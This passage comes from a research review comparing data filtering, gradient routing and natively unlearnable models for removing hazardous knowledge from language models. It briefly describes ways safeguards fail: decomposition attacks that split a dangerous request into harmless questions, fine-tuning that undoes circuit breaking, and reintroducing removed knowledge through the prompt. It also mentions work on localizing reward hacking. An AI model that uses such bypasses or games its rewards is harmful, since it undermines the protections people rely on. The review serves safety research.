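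Inspection is much less useful for rare errors. If one unflagged document in a million is hazardous, about 375 remain, but a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. A developer worried about 250 documents can't rely on random reading to find them. Deliberately searching the kinds of text the classifier may miss, such as protocols, foreign-language texts and forum threads, would make more sense.

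Absorption can act on documents that no person or classifier has flagged. But the developer can check whether it worked only after training, and only with correctly labeled test data. In the language-model experiments with missing labels, localized training also reduced general ability more than filtering with the same labels did.

The two methods may also fail on the same texts. If the features a classifier learned from journal articles don't fit a protocol, the classifier misses it, and a region trained on those articles may fail to absorb it for the same reason. Absorption should help more when the classifier misses a text for some other reason. In a blocklist pipeline, for instance, a virology page with only one listed term never reaches the classifier, even if its content closely resembles the labeled papers. A long article with a short dangerous passage might also score below a document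 classifier's threshold.

### Combining the two

Filtering conflicts with absorption because it removes the labeled forget data that the region must learn from before it can absorb anything. The simplest way to combine them is to extend the labels with a classifier and then route the flagged texts to the region instead of discarding them. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment had this design, because its labels came from a topic classifier. A developer could also discard the small part of the corpus that would be most dangerous to learn and route related texts to the region. The region could then absorb copies of the discarded texts that the filter missed, if it had learned suitable features from the related texts.

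Two tests combined filtering with a method other than localization. In one, O'Brien and colleagues added *circuit breaking*, which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting attacks that put example questions in the prompt. It also kept the model from using dangerous passages in the prompt, but it failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying such a passage.

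Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, came closer to using labels during training. They ranked documents by medical content and filtered out the top 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the top 5%. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This was about 20 times the 0.10 million tokens needed by a model with filtering alone, up from 3 times for the smallest model.

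The suppressed model also did worse on held-out medical papers and medical exam questions. The suppression therefore resembles absorption in that it affected medical text beyond the documents it used. But Glarou and Jaggi changed the whole network rather than a set-aside region, so their result doesn't show whether localization would add anything to a good filter. The suppressed model also did somewhat worse at biology than the filtered one. The 2.09 million tokens that undid the suppression amount to only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

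## Removing dangerous knowledge that is hard to define

A classifier can extend a developer's labels only if someone can say what the labels should be. A description of dangerous knowledge can fall short in three ways. The labels may miss examples that everyone would agree belong to the concept. Experts may disagree about where the concept ends. Or the danger may come from combining individually harmless pieces of knowledge, so no single text is an example of it.

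Nearly all the experiments on absorption concern examples that the labeling missed. When people disagree about what counts as dangerous, absorption still moves knowledge into the designated region, but it may divide dangerous from safe knowledge in a way that nobody chose. There is hardly any evidence that absorption helps with dangerous combinations of knowledge.

### Missed examples

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million tokens of forget data and a classifier finds 90% of them. Filtering leaves the model to learn fully from the other 10 million, while localized training should limit how much of that leaks into the ordinary parameters. In the Spanish experiment by Shilov and colleagues, leakage was at most 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. If leakage is 1% to 2% here, the ablated model knows as much about the target concept as an ordinary model trained on

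$$0.01\times 10\text{ million}=0.1\text{ million}\quad\text{to}\quad 0.02\times 10\text{ million}=0.2\text{ million}$$

tokens of it. A filter would have to find at least 99.8% of the forget data to do as well.

The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier's errors are random, as the missing labels were in the Spanish experiment. A real classifier will probably miss some kinds of text much more often than others. If it misses $m_k$ tokens of kind $k$, and that kind has leakage $\lambda_k$, the total exposure is

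$$E=\sum_k \lambda_k m_k.$$

Suppose 8 million of the missed tokens resemble the labeled ones and have 2% leakage. The other 2 million come from laboratory protocols unlike anything in the labeled set, and half of what they teach leaks. The protocols then contribute 1 million of the 1.16 million tokens of exposure:

| Assumption about the 10 million missed tokens | Equivalent exposure | Recall a filter would need |
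|---|---|---|
| Filtering (leakage of 100%) | 10 million | 90% |
| 1% leakage | 0.1 million | 99.9% |
| 2% leakage | 0.2 million | 99.8% |
| 7% leakage | 0.7 million | 99.3% |
| 2% on most, 50% on 2 million | 1.16 million | 98.8% |
| 2% on most, 100% on 2 million | 2.16 million | 97.8% |

Even the last row's average looks much better than filtering, but it is misleading because the model there has learned everything it could from the protocols, which may be the most dangerous part.

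The leakage rates are also uncertain. They come from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and nobody has measured leakage in a large model. They are probably too low, because Shilov and colleagues calculated them without output calibration. The region in this example is also more likely to memorize its labeled text, because it has much less of it. With 10% of the Spanish unlabeled, Shilov and colleagues' region would train on about 646 million labeled tokens, seven times as many as in this example.

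Measuring exposure in tokens assumes that the average prediction error reflects danger. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and that much text can be far more dangerous if it contains detailed instructions rather than general facts. A more capable model may also learn more from the same text. Without a relearning test on the bilingual model, the true leakage could be higher than the estimate based on loss.

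Finally, the comparison holds the labels fixed, but a developer who filters could lower the classifier's threshold to raise its recall. Localized training with 50% leakage would only match the benefit of raising a filter's recall from 90% to 95%, and raising the recall might well be easier.

### Disputed boundaries

Better labeling can't settle a disagreement about what to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high school chemistry. Removing all of it to prevent a model from producing dangerous information would probably be overbroad, but there is no obvious point at which chemistry becomes dangerous enough to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares defining what to remove to writing a reward function for reinforcement learning. Developers often discover what their definition left out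 only when the harmful capability appears in an unexpected form, so they may have to revise it several times.

With localized training, a model can lose knowledge from disputed texts even if they are left unlabeled. Suppose the labeled texts cover virology that everyone considers dangerous, and the disputed ones cover immunology. Some of the immunology will be learned in the same region as the virology and lost when that region is removed. The amount depends on which features the texts share, and this need not match anyone's judgment of the risk. A routine vaccine manual could share more features with the labeled texts than a dangerous protocol does.

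Labeling the disputed texts as retain data would preserve the immunology, along with any dangerous knowledge they contain. A more attractive option is to give these texts their own module and decide after training whether to delete it. GRAM, which has one removable module per concept, would allow this. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 left performance on general stories about the same and made removal only modestly weaker.

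But those modules covered separate story topics, and the four subjects in the more realistic experiment were also quite distinct. Virology and immunology overlap much more. Since GRAM activates every module on unlabeled text, a virology module and an immunology module could each learn part of the same fact, and deleting one would leave the other's part behind.

### Harmless pieces, dangerous combinations

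*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses animals to explain how a forbidden concept can be reintroduced after it is removed. A cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so a user can reintroduce the tiger by describing it. Removing stripes as well would make this harder, but it would also make the model worse at handling zebras.

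Absorption could help to remove what a model learns about tigers from texts that nobody labeled. It wouldn't remove the components of that knowledge, because the model also learns those from harmless texts about house cats and zebras. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real capabilities, which arise from many pieces of knowledge, possibly in different fields. Labels that mark the individual texts as harmless are correct, so the problem isn't incomplete labeling.

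People can exploit this deliberately through a *decomposition attack*, in which they split a dangerous request into ordinary questions and combine the answers. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems judging only the content of a question would refuse the original request but answer the parts.

No study of localized training seems to have tested the removal of a dangerous combination of facts, although a harmless version of the test would be easy to build. Researchers could invent some towns and rivers, then train a model on one set of documents that names each town's river and another that gives each river's color. They would route a third set, which directly states the color of each town's river, to the designated region. If the model can still work out the colors from the first two sets after that region is deleted, the deletion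 has removed the stated answers but not the ability to derive them.

### Useful knowledge deleted with the target

Absorption can also pull useful knowledge of neighboring subjects into the region, and removing the region then removes that knowledge too. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge with SGTM, their method of masking parameter gradients, the compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects was 38%.

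Some of that loss was unavoidable because of entanglement. Even the weak filter, which discarded only the articles labeled as biology, had a 7% penalty on those subjects, since biology helps a model learn medicine. Shilov and colleagues expect perfect filtering to have a larger penalty, because the weakly filtered model was still trained on some biology in other articles. The unavoidable part of the 38% is therefore probably above 7%, but nobody knows by how much. A better design could reduce the rest.

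Deletion can be more precise than this when the labels are complete. In GRAM, Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a sparse set of tokens specific to the module's subject. They don't report the same analysis for the model with half its labels missing, where absorption could have drawn in more neighboring knowledge.

Removing knowledge can make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid them in new situations. A coding assistant without its cybersecurity module could write insecure software, and users without access to that module may be the least likely to notice the flaws.

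### Knowledge that returns

Shumailov and colleagues use the term *ununlearning* for reintroducing removed knowledge through the prompt. It works even if the removal was perfect, since a model trained on no text about tigers can reason about them when the prompt describes them. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use dangerous passages supplied in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs, but a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

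In a post about GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reply that removal is still useful. If someone has to give a model huge amounts of virology text before it can help, the developer of a hosted model has a chance to notice, and the user has to pay to process the text. This is a good answer for hosted models and large bodies of knowledge. It is much weaker when a model's weights are public, because nobody monitors the prompts, or when an attacker needs only one short passage.

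A capable model may also infer the removed knowledge from what remains. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model without certain Wikipedia articles and tested it on facts they had found in only one article each. The model still preferred the correct answer for some of these facts, presumably because it could infer them from related articles. Better models will probably infer more, so a developer may have to remove a wider range of knowledge to achieve the same protection, and would then lose more useful neighboring knowledge.

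### Access control

Much of the difficulty comes from having to choose one set of knowledge for all users. Wybitul argues that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and that a system can't reliably learn this from the conversation because users can lie. Wybitul proposes that developers divide sensitive subjects into categories and require suitable proof for each, such as an identity check for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for high ones. Users without the proof couldn't get answers in that category.

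Verifying users' credentials reduces the harm from a disputed boundary, because people who need immunology can still have it. It also makes decomposition attacks harder, since even an ordinary-looking question in a sensitive category requires credentials. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Verification also creates a risk of surveillance and could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

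Removable modules could enforce such a scheme. Four GRAM modules give $2^4=16$ versions of a model from one training run. Nardo lists 15 categories of dangerous knowledge, and covering every combination of them by filtering would take 32,768 separate runs. Roland and colleagues found that a model with all four modules active was as good at virology as one with only the virology module. They could also restore a subject gradually, without changing general performance, by scaling its module's output by a factor that rose from zero to one.

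Wybitul suggests a different use of modules, in which the model activates its virology module when needed and an external program checks whether the user has permission. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. The idea is untested, and it depends heavily on absorption, because anything the ordinary parameters had learned from unlabeled texts would be available without activating the module.

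Anthropic already uses a simpler kind of access control. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers rerouted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests (Toohey, 2026, *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*). A rerouted user gets a model that is weaker at everything, whereas removing a module should, in principle, affect only one subject.

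### Localization or filtering

Nardo argues that localization is preferable to filtering because it handles imperfect labels better and lets developers restore access for trusted users. Localization might also help with monitoring, because a developer could gradually weaken the region that holds the dangerous knowledge and see when the model's behavior depends on it. This is impossible if the knowledge is absent or spread throughout the network.

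In response, Sanderson thinks that frontier developers will choose between routing and filtering based on performance, and that filtering performs better. For models with public weights, Sanderson adds that filtered models are known to resist relearning, while routing just 20 virology tokens seemed to remove much less than the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues. Labeling more of the data would narrow this gap, but if nearly all of it were labeled, filtering would again perform better. Sanderson grants that routing with partial labels is feasible much more often than thorough filtering.

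Later experiments weaken some of these objections. Both SGTM and GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, though only in tests where no labels were deliberately hidden. The loss of performance is harder to dismiss. SGTM did clearly worse than filtering on general knowledge. GRAM came much closer, but it still did slightly worse on general text when half the labels were missing.

The first commenter on Nardo's post raised another objection. They expected gradients to pass back through the region and teach its contents to earlier layers, and gave a probability of about 63% that the network would learn the unwanted behavior significantly better than with filtering. In the experiments with labels missing at random, the network learned it less well than with filtering. SGTM's mask prevents labeled texts from changing the earlier layers' ordinary parameters. Unlabeled texts can still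 change those parameters through gradients that pass back through the region, so the commenter could still be right about text unlike the labeled examples.

Filtering can also provide access control. A developer can train one model on filtered data, then add a LoRA adapter trained on each dangerous subject for trusted users. This did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, so access control alone is a weak reason to prefer localization. However, GRAM's modules worked well together, whereas LoRA got worse in every subject when all four adapters were active. GRAM also removed much more dangerous knowledge when labels were missing, and only this advantage depends on absorption.

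Localized training is also difficult to use in practice. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Filtering, by contrast, changes only the data. Nobody knows whether the separation between modules would survive later stages of training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. GRAM's largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the experiment with missing labels used a much smaller one.

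Filtering is probably the better choice for a developer who wants one model and can get a classifier that finds nearly all the forget data. The case for localization is stronger when finding the last few percent would mean discarding a lot of useful text, or when the developer wants many versions of the same model. Comparing the two methods at equal general performance, with a classifier tuned separately for each, would give much better evidence for choosing between them.

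### Natively unlearnable models

GRAM needs a module for every category that a developer might want to remove, which isn't practical for millions of separate requests. Ghosal and colleagues designed *natively unlearnable* models, or NULLs, for this case. They divide the training data into *sources*, such as individual articles, so that a developer can switch off any one source after training.

In the Wikipedia experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons in each MLP layer. Every article used all the shared neurons and 100 of the sinks, which a random number generator seeded with the article's title selected. Two articles therefore had $100\times100/8000=1.25$ sinks in common on average. This allowed the model to treat about 6 million articles as separate sources without separate parameters for each.

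NULLs rely on interference, without masking gradients between the shared neurons and the sinks. When a fact appears in only one article, training on other articles constantly disturbs what the shared neurons learn about it. Each of that article's sinks is active for only about one in 80 other articles, so the sinks retain the fact better and learn it first. Little error then remains for the shared neurons to correct. This closely resembles the reduced error in the standard explanation of absorption, except that the sinks store a fact because it is rare rather than because someone labeled it as dangerous.

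To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. When a model retrained without the article couldn't answer the question, the replacement made the correct answer no more probable than the average wrong one. It hardly affected facts that appeared in several articles or facts that the retrained model could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO, which act after training, damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were supposed to remove.

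The method also worked for a larger source. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and all seven Harry Potter books. They treated the books as one source and sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned them at a similar rate. NPO's effect, by contrast, disappeared within 10 steps of fine-tuning. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.0% for NULLs and 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

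NULLs don't solve the problem of missing labels, though. Every document in these experiments had a source label. The design may even make it harder to remove a whole subject. If a virology fact appears in a known article and in several forum threads that nobody has identified, NULLs should treat it as shared knowledge and keep it after the article's sinks are turned off. That would suit an author who wants only the article removed, but not a developer who wants the fact gone.

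A developer could instead put all virology texts into one source before training, but would have to find them first. Clustering texts by meaning might help, provided protocols and journal articles end up in the same cluster. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling removal requests that don't match a predefined source is an open problem, so the developer must still anticipate before training which texts a request will cover.

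### Current use

In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models, including Claude, and isn't sure it ever will. It calls the results preliminary and describes a deeper open problem, entanglement, in which some dangerous capabilities may be inseparable from general knowledge.

As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have announced a production model trained with gradient routing. Research continues, and a version for reinforcement learning, GRAFT, appeared in October. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the GRAFT experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. Filtering is much more widely used. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as evidence that frontier developers increasingly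 filter their pretraining data.
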